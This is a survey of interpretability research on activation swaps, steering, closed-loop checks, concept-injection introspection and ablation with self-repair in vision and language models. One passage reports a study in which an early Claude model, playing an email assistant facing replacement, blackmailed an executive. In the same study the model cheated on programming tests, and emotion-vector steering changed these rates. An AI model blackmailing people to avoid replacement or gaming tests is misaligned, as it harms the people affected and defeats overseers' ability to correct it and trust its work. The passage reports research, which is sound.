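The two ends of this pattern are unsurprising. Copying the changed word's activation at the start is almost the same as changing the word, and at the end the last position determines the answer. Where the shift between them happens and how abrupt it is are more informative. For image pairs, average recovery jumped from 0.09 to 0.51 in a single layer in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and from 0.39 to 0.90 in Gemma-3-12B.

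Copying a whole position also moves everything stored there, so these swaps alone cannot show that the last position holds a verdict about safety. Two other results make this more plausible. The researchers averaged the difference between safe and unsafe activations over all the other pairs, and adding this direction changed the answer at about the same depth as the swap did. How far an activation lay along a similar direction also predicted each model's own answer, including its mistakes. For image pairs at the handoff layer, the AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.995 for the model's answer, but never above about 0.82 for the correct answer. The late activation therefore seems to hold the model's decision, whether or not it is correct.

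Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues point out that the swaps do not show that any of these activations is necessary, and that a weak effect at one position could mean that several positions share the information. The image pairs are also less clean than the text pairs, because 46 of the 60 differ slightly outside the region the researchers meant to change.

### Visual cues that leave their place

The same movement of information occurs in image classifiers. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied classifiers that rely on misleading cues, such as a water background as evidence for a waterbird. They paired each image with a version without the cue and kept the pairs in which removing it lowered the score of the predicted class. Then, at one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the cue-free image. They measured the effect with a form of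 the recovery formula that they call withdrawability:

withdrawability = (original score − score after the swap) ÷ (original score − score without the cue)

Suppose the score is 8 for the original image and 5 without the cue. If a swap in an early layer lowers the score from 8 to 5.5, withdrawability is 2.5 ÷ 3 = 0.83. If the same swap in a late layer lowers it only to 7.7, withdrawability is 0.1. Wang and Lu keep values below 0 and above 1 because they show when a swap pushes the score the wrong way or too far. They prefer swapping activations to setting them to zero because the replacements come from running the same model on an otherwise similar image.

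They tested a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on a bird dataset and a car dataset. In 86% to 93% of the pairs, withdrawability fell to a low level and stayed there for several layers, a state they call lock-in. Lock-in typically began between 57% and 66% of the way through the network. In most pairs, the difference between the two runs had started to spread beyond the cue's original location before lock-in began.

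The paper's subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, refers to removing a cue from its original location inside the network, not from the photograph. After a certain depth, this no longer removes the cue's effect, because other locations now carry it. Some lock-in is unsurprising in a vision transformer, since swapping patches in the final layers of Huang and Chang's counting network also did not change the answer. It is more surprising that lock-in often begins little more than halfway through the network.

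Wang and Lu used this result to correct the classifiers. They trained a small module to choose a layer before lock-in and reconstruct the cue-free activations there, so no cue-free image is needed after training. Accuracy on the group with the most errors rose from 75.8% to 93.8% on the bird images and from 47.7% to 77.3% on the car images. Resetting the activations at one fixed layer raised it to 91.4% and 73.9%, so most of the improvement did not depend on choosing a different layer for each image.

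### Parts that drive a task and parts that encode its concept

Swaps can also show that the clearest representation of a concept is not the one that produces the answer. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations between words, such as opposites, synonyms and plurals, in four language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a few examples and then a new word, in one of three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, or multiple choice.

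The researchers ranked the models' attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, in two ways. The first ranking used swaps. A normal prompt might pair hot with cold and big with small, then ask about "clean". A scrambled prompt paired house with cold and eagle with small, which removed the relation. The researchers copied each head's average activation from normal prompts into the scrambled one and measured how much the probability of "dirty" rose. A strict advocate of swaps might prefer to copy activations from single runs, because no one input necessarily produced the average.

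The second ranking, which involved no edits, favoured heads whose outputs were similar for prompts about the same relation, whatever the format. In each of the four models, the two rankings shared no heads in their top five and between zero and four in their top 20. Copying activations from one format into another picked out the same causal heads as before, so the first ranking's use of swaps within one format does not explain the difference.

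The researchers then added up the outputs of the top heads on each list, calling the sum for the causal heads a function vector and the sum for the others a concept vector. They added each vector to a model's activation while the model read a prompt that mixed two tasks, giving opposites and translating into French. Without an edit, Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to the start of the French translation of "salty" and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which piece of text gained the most probability, in percentage points, after each edit.

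| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English open questions | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French open questions | "su", the start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector encodes both the relation and the prompt format. If it comes from multiple-choice prompts, it makes the model begin a multiple-choice answer. The concept vector leads to the same English word each time, although its effects were generally smaller across the experiments when the formats matched.

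These results complicate the claim that the concept heads are unused. Swapping them did not restore the relation in a scrambled prompt, and adding the concept vector had little effect on a prompt without examples. Adding the vector did work when the prompt already contained the relation alongside a competing one. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may detect the relation and pass it on to the heads that carry it out, or that they may belong to a separate backup mechanism that has little effect while the main one works. Disabling the function-vector heads and then repeating the swaps could help decide between these explanations, since a backup should matter more once the main mechanism is gone.

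## The view that the model must judge again after the edit

In most of the experiments so far, the researcher edits an activation and reads one result, such as a score, a species name or the next word. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) argues that a changed prediction does not show which visual property the edited feature represents. When Stevens and colleagues turned down the "blue feathers" feature and the answer became "Clark's nutcracker", the feature might have represented the colour, the texture of the plumage or something else that blue jays have and nutcrackers lack. Supporters of closed-loop checks therefore predict how the same model will answer a question about the concept itself after the edit, and then ask it.

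The model can be made to judge again in two ways. In the inner loop, the researcher edits the activation and, with the edit in place, asks the model for a rating, a description, a preference or a report. In the outer loop, the researcher changes the concept in the image, or turns an edited activation back into an image, and the model processes the new image from the beginning. The inner loop differs from ordinary steering mainly in the question the researcher asks. The outer loop produces an image that people can also inspect.

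### A full check on one feature

For a model that can answer questions about photographs, a full check of "blue feathers" would have six steps:

1. Find a feature whose highest values come from patches that show blue feathers.
2. Locate what drives it in this photograph, for example with a heatmap, and confirm that it is the plumage and not the sky.
3. Write down a prediction. Turning the feature down should lower the model's rating of how blue the bird is and change the species to one without blue plumage, but it should not affect a rating of the beak's length.
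4. Make the edit, in the activation for the inner loop and in the photograph for the outer loop.
5. Ask the model the same questions again.
6. Repeat the test with controls, such as a random direction of the same length, an equally large change to the background, and a question that has nothing to do with colour.

Running both loops helps to explain a failed prediction. Suppose the rating of blueness falls from 8 to 2 when the researcher repaints the bird grey, but stays at 8 when they turn the feature down. The model can evidently judge blueness, but it does not need this feature to do so. Now suppose turning the feature down lowers the rating, but repainting the bird leaves the feature's value unchanged. The feature can affect the judgement, but it isn't tracking blue plumage in this photograph. Most of the studies below include only some of the six steps.

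Robotics uses "closed loop" differently, for a system whose actions change what its sensors record next. The simulated robot arm that Jin and colleagues studied ran in such a loop, but they never had the model judge the concept they had edited. By contrast, researchers can run an outer-loop check on a driving model using recorded scenes, without moving a car.

### Descriptions and labels

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues ran an inner-loop check on six small models that take an image and a text prompt. They used a driving simulator to make street scenes that differ in one concept, such as whether a pedestrian is present, and trained linear probes to tell apart the activations these scenes produce. They then added a probe's weights to the activations, or subtracted them, while the model answered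 the prompt "Describe the image briefly."

In one scene, the model Ovis2.5 first described a person walking across a rural road. After an edit towards "no person", it described the road, barn and cornfields but no person. In another model, an edit from one person to two changed the description from a man crossing the road to a man and a woman. In a third model, an edit changed the description of a truck's blinker from left to right. The prompt doesn't mention pedestrians or blinkers, so a general tendency to answer "yes" cannot explain these changes.

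Theodoridis and colleagues write that the rest of each description remained accurate, but other details changed in some of their examples. In the rural scene, the stop sign became a yield sign, and in another scene, a traffic barrel became a barrier and a fence. Edits to which way a pedestrian or bicycle was facing did not have the expected effect. The probes had read that concept poorly, so the researchers may never have had the right direction to add to the activations.

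Harada and Hamada (2026) compare the internal readout with the model's answer more directly in *Psychological Concept Neurons*. They gave Llama 3 8B the 60 statements of a standard personality questionnaire and asked which of five traits, such as extraversion, each statement describes. They then ranked neurons by how well their activations distinguished the statements for each trait. To push the model from the correct trait to a target trait, they raised the activations of the top 30% of neurons for the target trait unusually high and lowered those for the correct trait unusually low.

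When the researchers made this edit at layer 16, a linear probe's prediction switched to the target trait in more than 80% of trials for some traits, and it rarely switched to any other. The model's own answer switched to the target in at most about half of the trials, even when they edited neurons throughout the network. Edits towards agreeableness or negative emotionality often produced "extraversion" instead. When they edited layer 16 alone, the model's answer almost never switched to the target.

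The probe's response is unsurprising, because the researchers had selected neurons by how well they separated the same labels that the probe predicts. Harada and Hamada suggest that processing elsewhere in the network diluted the effect on the answers. A researcher who checked the edit only with a probe would have greatly overestimated its effect on the model.

### Emotion vectors, preferences and misconduct

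A stronger inner-loop test asks for a judgement that doesn't mention the edited concept. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character experiences that emotion. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards and computed

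v = (average h over the stories for one emotion) − (average h over all the emotions)

They then recorded activations on emotionally neutral text, found the main directions along which these vary, and deleted those directions from v. This reduces the influence of features unrelated to emotion, such as topic and style.

For the preference experiment, the researchers wrote 64 activities, from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping to defraud elderly people. They asked the model to choose between two activities at a time, in all 4,032 ordered pairs, and summarised the choices with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted scored 2,465 and the fraud scored 583. In separate runs without edits, they measured how active each emotion vector was while the model read each activity. The correlation between activation and Elo score was 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74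 for "hostile".

The researchers could use these correlations to predict the effects of the edit. They split the activities into two halves, added an emotion vector to the activations while the model read activities from one half, and left the other half unedited as a control. Adding "blissful" raised the edited activities by 212 Elo points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points raises the chance of choosing an activity over an equally rated rival from 50% to about 77%, and a loss of 303 lowers it to about 15%. Across the 35 vectors tested, the size of the shift correlated at 0.85 with the correlations from the unedited runs.

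General damage cannot explain this pattern, because edits of the same strength moved the choices in opposite directions. The result is less specific to individual emotions, because the main direction along which the emotion vectors differ separates pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones and has a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of pleasure. "Blissful" may therefore work mostly because it is positive. The edits were also large. In each of several layers, the researchers added a vector half as long as the average activation. They added it at the words for the activity, so they may have changed how the model interpreted the activity as well as how strongly it preferred it.

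Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes how the edits affected misconduct. In one test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector increased this rate, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it. The two edits had the same effects on cheating in programming tasks whose tests no legitimate solution could pass.

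Ordinary runs fit this account. During one of the programming tasks, the "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and became less active after the cheat passed the tests. The "anger" vector had a less simple effect. Adding a moderate amount increased blackmail, but adding a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer threaten to do so.

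### Asking a model whether it notices the edit

In some inner-loop studies, researchers ask the model about the edit itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told several Claude models that researchers might inject "thoughts" into their activations, and asked whether they detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added a vector for a word such as "bread" to the activations, a method Lindsey calls concept injection. Each vector was the activation for a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" minus the average activation for other words.

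At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, and it never claimed an injection in 100 trials without one. To count as a success, the answer had to be coherent, name the right concept, and report the injection before mentioning the concept. The order matters because the vector can push the word straight into the output. If a researcher injects "bread" and asks what the model is thinking about, the model can answer "I am thinking about bread" without recognizing an internal state. But there is no obvious reason the vector would make the model first report an injection.

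Injecting a vector might increase "yes" answers by making the model more likely to agree with anything. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) used control questions on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found that a general shift towards "yes" accounted for the whole effect. Researchers therefore need to run this control on each new model.

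*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied models with public weights. It scored detecting an injection separately from naming the concept, because a model that names the concept may only be reading out what the researcher inserted. In one setting, Google's Gemma 3 27B reported 10.8% of injections and made no false reports. When the researchers deleted a direction associated with refusing requests, it reported 63.8%, with false reports in 7.3% of trials without an injection. A failure to report an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit had no effect. For example, after Lindsey injected "ocean" into Opus 4.1, it once answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

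A model might also detect that something has changed without identifying what. In Lindsey's tests, random vectors produced a report in 9 of 100 trials, but only at high strength, and the words the model reported followed no pattern. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) accounts for this possibility by sorting positive answers into correct, wrong and vague. *Latent Introspection* (2026) addresses the risk that the vector pushes words directly into the answer. In its experiments, the model generates no text while the injection is active, so the injection can affect the answer only through the activations it altered earlier.

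Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, designed a task in which repeating the injected concept doesn't help. They listed ten words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model for the label of the affected position. They read the answer from the first token the model would generate, so they don't need a second model to grade it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over six ways of labelling the positions. When a concept is injected, guessing among the ten positions would give 10%.

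| Model | Injection at one position | No injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0 | 87.8 |

When the researchers injected random directions of the same size, accuracy on the position was below chance. Accuracy was also low when they wrote the concept's name into the list instead of injecting its vector. But the scores apply only to favourable concepts, because the researchers kept the 300 concepts that the models had located best in earlier trials. Llama's false reports depended heavily on the labels. When the labels were shuffled digits, it correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection.

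Zou and colleagues then used swaps to find out how the model produces the report. A small set of attention heads in the middle layers affected whether the model named any position, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which position it named. Replacing the outputs of the middle-layer heads with those from a run without an injection suppressed reports, even when the later heads still carried the position.

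All these studies insert a concept that the model had no reason to represent, so they test whether it can report an internal state but do not show that it ordinarily uses that state. Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to showing this. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's previous answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey added the "bread" vector to the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its judgement therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the text.

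### Turning an edited feature back into a picture

The outer loop has a longer history in image classification. In 2021, researchers at Google introduced StylEx, which trained an image generator to reproduce pictures while preserving a classifier's judgement of them. The researchers then searched for generator settings that changed both the picture and the classifier's answer, so that people could see which visible changes affected that answer.

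Gu and colleagues start from a learned feature of the image model instead. Their method, RecSAEI, addresses the ambiguity of heatmaps when several properties occupy the same patches. They scale the feature up or down in the patches where it is most active, using the same edit as Stevens and colleagues. They then add a new step, passing the edited patches through the last layer of the image model and into a decoder, a separate network trained to draw a picture from such activations. In one example, the photographs that most strongly activated a feature suggested pale tail feathers, but they also fitted a spread tail or a bird in flight. When the feature was turned up, the tail in the decoded picture became whiter.

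To test whether such pictures help people or models interpret features, the researchers selected 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and image model. For each feature, they found five pairs of photographs that looked similar overall but activated it to very different degrees. GPT-5.6 Terra, a language model from OpenAI that also accepts images, predicted which photograph in each pair activated the feature more. It saw different kinds of evidence: photographs with high activations, photographs with low ones, and edited pictures with the feature turned down and up. The table shows its accuracy in per cent; guessing would give 50%.

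| Photographs and image model | High examples | High + edited | High + low | High + low + edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB birds, DINOv3 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB birds, SigLIP 2 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
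| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

The edited pictures improved accuracy by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points for birds and cars. Adding ordinary photographs with low activations helped more in every case. On ImageNet, which contains photographs of many kinds of object, the edited pictures lowered the accuracy of predictions for DINOv3 by 3.3 points when GPT-5.6 Terra was given only high-activation examples, and by 0.7 points when it was also given low-activation ones. Gu and colleagues note that the more active photograph is easier to identify in ImageNet because the categories there are broader. That could explain why the edited pictures would add little, but not why they lowered accuracy.

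They also closed the loop by feeding the drawn picture back into the image model. For this they used features of its summary vector, which collects information from all the patches. The decoder can't draw from the summary vector, so they traced each summary feature back to the patch features that influence it most. They then added the directions of those patch features, each weighted by its influence:

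h′ₚ = hₚ + s‖H‖uₚ

Here hₚ is the activation at patch p; uₚ is the weighted sum at that patch, rescaled to a fixed overall length; ‖H‖ is the combined length of all the patch activations; and s is the strength of the edit. The researchers tested each of 128 summary features on five bird photographs. Edits along the plain gradient ruined the picture once s passed 0.01, while edits using the sum of patch features kept working at much higher strengths and changed other summary features less.

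When the image model processed the new pictures, the summary features moved in the intended direction 87.0% of the time. Single patch features did so only 64.4% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Gu and colleagues attribute the errors to the limitations of current autoencoders and decoders. Even a perfect score would not show whether a classifier uses the white tail, because the test measures only the feature's new value in the image model. Testing that would require showing the classifier the new pictures and checking which species it predicts.

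### Changing the scene itself

Editing the photograph directly is simpler. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, did this with a planner that chooses a car's path from one front camera, the car's recent motion and the intended route. They used an image editor to change traffic lights from green to red or add stop signs and pedestrians, and kept the other two inputs fixed. In one scene, turning the light red changed the planned path from driving on to stopping.

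Gagvani and colleagues then combined the two loops. For each SAE feature that responded strongly to an edited scene, they measured how much the scene had changed the feature and how much the planner braked when they turned that feature up. If the planner brakes at red lights because of these features, the two numbers should agree. They had the same sign in 61% of cases, and their correlation was 0.17. Gagvani and colleagues call the alignment consistently positive but moderate. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation, so it is weak evidence that the features that respond to a red light are the ones that make the planner brake, and many of them may be present without the planner using them.

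Other outer-loop tests start from the concepts a model gives as its reasons. In *EDCT-Bench*, Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) asked six models from 2024 and 2025 a question about an image and then asked them to explain their answers. Another language model extracted the visual concepts from each explanation, and an image editor changed them one after another. In one example, a model identified a racket by its strings. After the researchers replaced the strings with a solid surface and asked again, the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

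An unchanged answer isn't always a failure. A model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen can still recognise it without the headlights, as long as it stops citing them. Ding and colleagues therefore gave each response one point if the answer was consistent with the edited image and one if the explanation was, and multiplied the two:

consistency = (answer: 0 or 1) × (explanation: 0 or 1)

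The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 0.60 over 300 questions, and the others averaged between 0.44 and 0.57. The averages ranged from 0.47 to 0.65 on driving scenes and from 0.22 to 0.43 on questions about three-dimensional space. The models were more likely to get the answer right than to correct the explanation.

The test edits the picture rather than the activations, and Ding and colleagues do not claim that it reveals a model's internal reasoning. A model may fail because its original explanation was a rationalisation or because it misread the edited picture. A pass shows only that these particular edits exposed no inconsistency.

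### When the agreement is built in

A critic can object that the loop may close whatever the feature represents, especially when one model supplies the feature, the edit and the verdict. Call the image model F and the decoder G, and suppose that the decoder draws so faithfully that the image model recovers every edited activation:

F(G(h′)) = h′

The feature would then return with the value the researcher gave it, whether or not its name was right, and so would an arbitrary direction. The 87.0% agreement in RecSAEI therefore measures how well the decoder preserves an edit more than it measures what the feature represents. Part of the agreement also comes from how the researchers chose the edit, because they picked patch features for their influence on the same summary feature they measured afterwards.

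The usual reply is to use a judge that had no part in the edit. GPT-5.6 Terra had this role in the test with paired photographs, where it had to predict activations on natural images it had not seen before. But an outside judge can only establish what the edit changed in the picture. A full check also requires the original model to judge the edited picture, to test whether the change affects that model's decisions.

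Outside judges have their own biases. When Ding and colleagues replaced the language model that extracts concepts and grades answers, the score for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.60 to 0.54 with one image editor and from 0.61 to 0.53 with another. Changing the image editor instead changed the score by only 0.01. To calibrate the grading, they compared it with the judgements of two people, who agreed on 88 of 100 edits. The automatic score matched them on 83 of those 88.

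Image editors often change more than the researcher requested. An editor that paints a blue jay grey may also dull the sky, and either change could lower the score for "blue jay". Ding and colleagues outline the target object and accept an edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and less than 30% of those outside it did. This check removes the worst failures, and its decisions agreed with one person's in 90% of cases and another's in 95%. But an edit can still pass with nearly 30% of the background changed. An equally large edit to the background alone would show how much this affects the score.

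In the inner loop, a changed report may only repeat the concept the researcher inserted. For example, a model edited towards "two people" might describe two pedestrians without using the concept for anything else. The best reply is to predict a change in behaviour that doesn't involve naming the concept, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with preferences and cheating. When they reduced "calm", the model cheated more and its text became openly emotional, with outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the text showed no sign of emotion and the reasoning read as composed and methodical. In those cases the vector changed the model's behaviour without naming the concept in the output, so a researcher who checked only the wording would have missed its effect.

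## If nothing changes, is the concept unused?

Even a researcher who measures the right behaviour can miss an effect if another part of the network makes up for the edit. Researchers who remove a concept to test whether the network uses it take an unchanged output as evidence that it doesn't. Critics reply that the output may be unchanged only because the network has a backup.

A very small network shows how this can happen. Let

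y = max(a, b)

and suppose that a and b are both 1, so that y is 1. Setting a to zero leaves y at 1 because b is still 1, and setting b to zero leaves it at 1 because of a. Setting both to zero lowers y from 1 to 0. Someone who removed one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though together they determine the whole output. Each has a necessity of 0, while the pair has a necessity of 1.

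Now suppose that b is only 0.5. Removing b still changes nothing, and neither does a small change to it, so its gradient is also zero. The same is true of a third number, c, that the network never uses. The difference between b and c appears only once a is removed. The output is then 0.5, and removing b lowers it to 0, while removing c has no effect. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, that a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from a part that does nothing.

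If a network outputs the larger of two features, a and b, it is fair to call b unused on an input where a is larger, but b may be larger on another input. An edit to one feature that leaves the output unchanged can therefore support the claim that the network does not need that feature on the inputs tested. The claim that the network does not use the concept is broader, because other features may carry the same concept.

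### The early dispute over single units

Researchers argued about this before sparse autoencoders were common. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos and colleagues (2018) asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than units with no clear preference. They removed units one at a time and measured how much performance fell. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was −0.428, so the units that were easiest to interpret were, if anything, less important than the others.

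Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. Removing a unit that responded to beds barely changed overall accuracy but reduced accuracy by more than 10% in classes such as bedroom and youth hostel. Averaging easily hides such damage. If a removal lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points in two of a network's 365 classes, overall accuracy falls by only about 0.05 points. Bau and colleagues later found the same pattern when they removed ski-resort units from a scene classifier.

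Redundancy was another possible reason for the disagreement. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe further work from 2018 that confirmed the result for single units, but in which removing units cumulatively suggested that selective units do help the network.

### How later layers compensate

In language models, the layers after an edit can also compensate for it, which is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model completing 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's top word. The total effect is the change in that score when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers respond. For most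 layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although they had expected it to be at least as large because a removal might also disrupt later layers.

Two kinds of layer compensated for the removal. Some later attention layers contributed more. For example, layer 20 contributed much more after attention layer 18 was removed. The late MLP layers, which process each position separately, normally lower the score of the top word, and they lowered it less once the layer promoting that word was gone. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Attention layers compensated more after early removals, while MLP layers did almost all of the compensating after a removal at layer 23 of 32.

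Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour when they removed single attention heads while models read ordinary text. They define

self-repair = (change in the score) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The amount varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model overcorrected and did better without the head. Part of the repair came from normalisation, a step that rescales the activation to a standard size. Removing a head usually shrinks the activation, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, whether or not the model has a backup for the concept. This alone made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, although Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough guide.

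The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary", and three attention heads help copy the name to the output. When Gong and colleagues removed all three, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined contribution of eight other heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding those eight at their ordinary outputs, so that they could not compensate, lowered the preference by a further 0.57. Removing the three main heads and the eight backups together had an effect 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects.

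### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on after a removal. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons responsible for more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then moved these neurons step by step from their ordinary values to their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured what later parts of the model contributed. They describe the result as a straight line:

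contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the ordinary run, 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they have the values for the opposite answer. Of 81 later directions, 68 changed roughly in proportion to λ, whereas a part that switched on only after a loss would have stayed flat at first and then risen. For 52 of them γ was negative, meaning that they oppose the main neurons in ordinary runs too, and the removal ends that opposition. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. They tested only one kind of task in these models and chose directions linked to words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. But seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's name task also behaved as counterweights. The figures from Gong and colleagues fit this account in one respect, because the eight backups already contributed 0.57 before anyone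 removed the main heads.

Removing a head may lower a score only slightly because a later neuron was already cancelling most of the head's effect, or because a backup made up for most of the loss. Suppose the head adds 1 to the score and the later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by 0.3, which accurately measures the head's net contribution. Removing the neuron as well would change nothing more. If a backup had instead replaced 0.7 of the loss, removing the backup as well would lower the score by another 0.7. Removing both components can therefore distinguish the two cases.

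Ahmad and colleagues also show that setting a neuron to zero may not remove its information. For a replacement value v,

λ = 2(m − v) ÷ Δ

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two matching statements, and Δ is its value on the other statement minus its value on this one. Suppose the neuron is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, so m is 4. On the true statement, Δ is −2, and setting the neuron to zero gives a λ of −4, far beyond the value for "false". On the false statement, Δ is 2 and λ is +4, so the edit strengthens the evidence for the answer the model was already giving. A researcher who looked only at false statements would see no change of verdict and might conclude that the neuron was unused. Setting it to 4 would give a λ of 0 in both cases.

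### Eight features in an aircraft classifier

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) reports a null result from an image model, a ConvNeXt network that sorts photographs into 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. The network's last feature layer computes 768 numbers at each location in a 7 × 7 grid over the image. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 features on these activations and chose eight features by eye. These eight responded mainly to parts such as landing gear, cabin windows, cockpits and the struts between a biplane's wings.

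For each feature, Sharma took the 50 test patches that activated it most. One edit switched the feature off only at its strongest location, and another switched it off at all 49 locations. Sharma repeated both edits with random features and measured every change against a run with the SAE's unedited reconstruction, so that reconstruction error would not count as an effect. In a separate test, Sharma blurred the image, either at the feature's location or in the 3 × 3 block around it, and blurred random places in the same image as controls. The table gives averages over the eight features. The margin is the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes.

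| Edit | Drop in correct class's score | Drop in margin | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature off, one location | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0% |
| Random feature off, one location | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Feature off, all 49 locations | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0% |
| Random feature off, all 49 locations | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0% |
| Patch blurred | 0.478 | 0.623 | 1.5% |
| Random patch blurred | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.5% |
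| 3 × 3 block blurred | 4.503 | 4.909 | 22.0% |
| Random 3 × 3 block blurred | 1.074 | 1.106 | 4.5% |

Sharma concludes that the features point to regions the classifier relies on, but that no single feature determines the answer, because the evidence is spread over several features and locations. Later layers probably don't repair the effect of the edit, since only an averaging step and the classifier layers follow it. Any backups are probably other features in the same layer. Sharma acknowledges that removing one feature at a time may underestimate the role of the broader concept, and proposes removing related features as a group.

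The result at one location was almost guaranteed, because the network averages all 49 locations before it classifies the image, which reduces the effect of an edit at one of them to 1/49. The random control is also weak, because most SAE features are inactive at any given location. Random features that were active in the same images would have made a fairer comparison.

Blurring also damages more than the concept, because it affects everything in a 3 × 3 block, which covers up to nine of the 49 locations. It shows that the classifier uses something near the landing gear, which could be the engine or the shape of the fuselage. Switching off a feature everywhere did have a small effect, lowering the score by 0.098 on average and by 0.237 for a feature specific to the Boeing 747. The predictions stayed the same because enough other evidence supported the classifier's answer.

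### The choice of features

Removing several features together helps only if they are the right ones. Tiwari and colleagues used a probe to read truth from a language model's activations. Deleting the probe's whole direction flipped the model's answer to 18.1% of statements. Removing the 16 SAE features most closely aligned with the probe flipped the answer to 6.8%. Removing the 16 that ranked high both for alignment and for how sensitive the output was to them flipped the answer to 12.1%.

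Another set of 16 features was selected based on both activation strength and alignment. In a separate comparison, removing this set flipped 17.6% of answers, almost as many as deleting the whole direction, yet it shared only three features with the set chosen by alignment alone. Testing only the best-aligned features would have seriously underestimated the direction's effect. The size of the edit doesn't explain the difference, because removing the best-aligned features took away 13.9% of the activation's length, while removing the 16 that also ranked high for sensitivity took away 5.7%.

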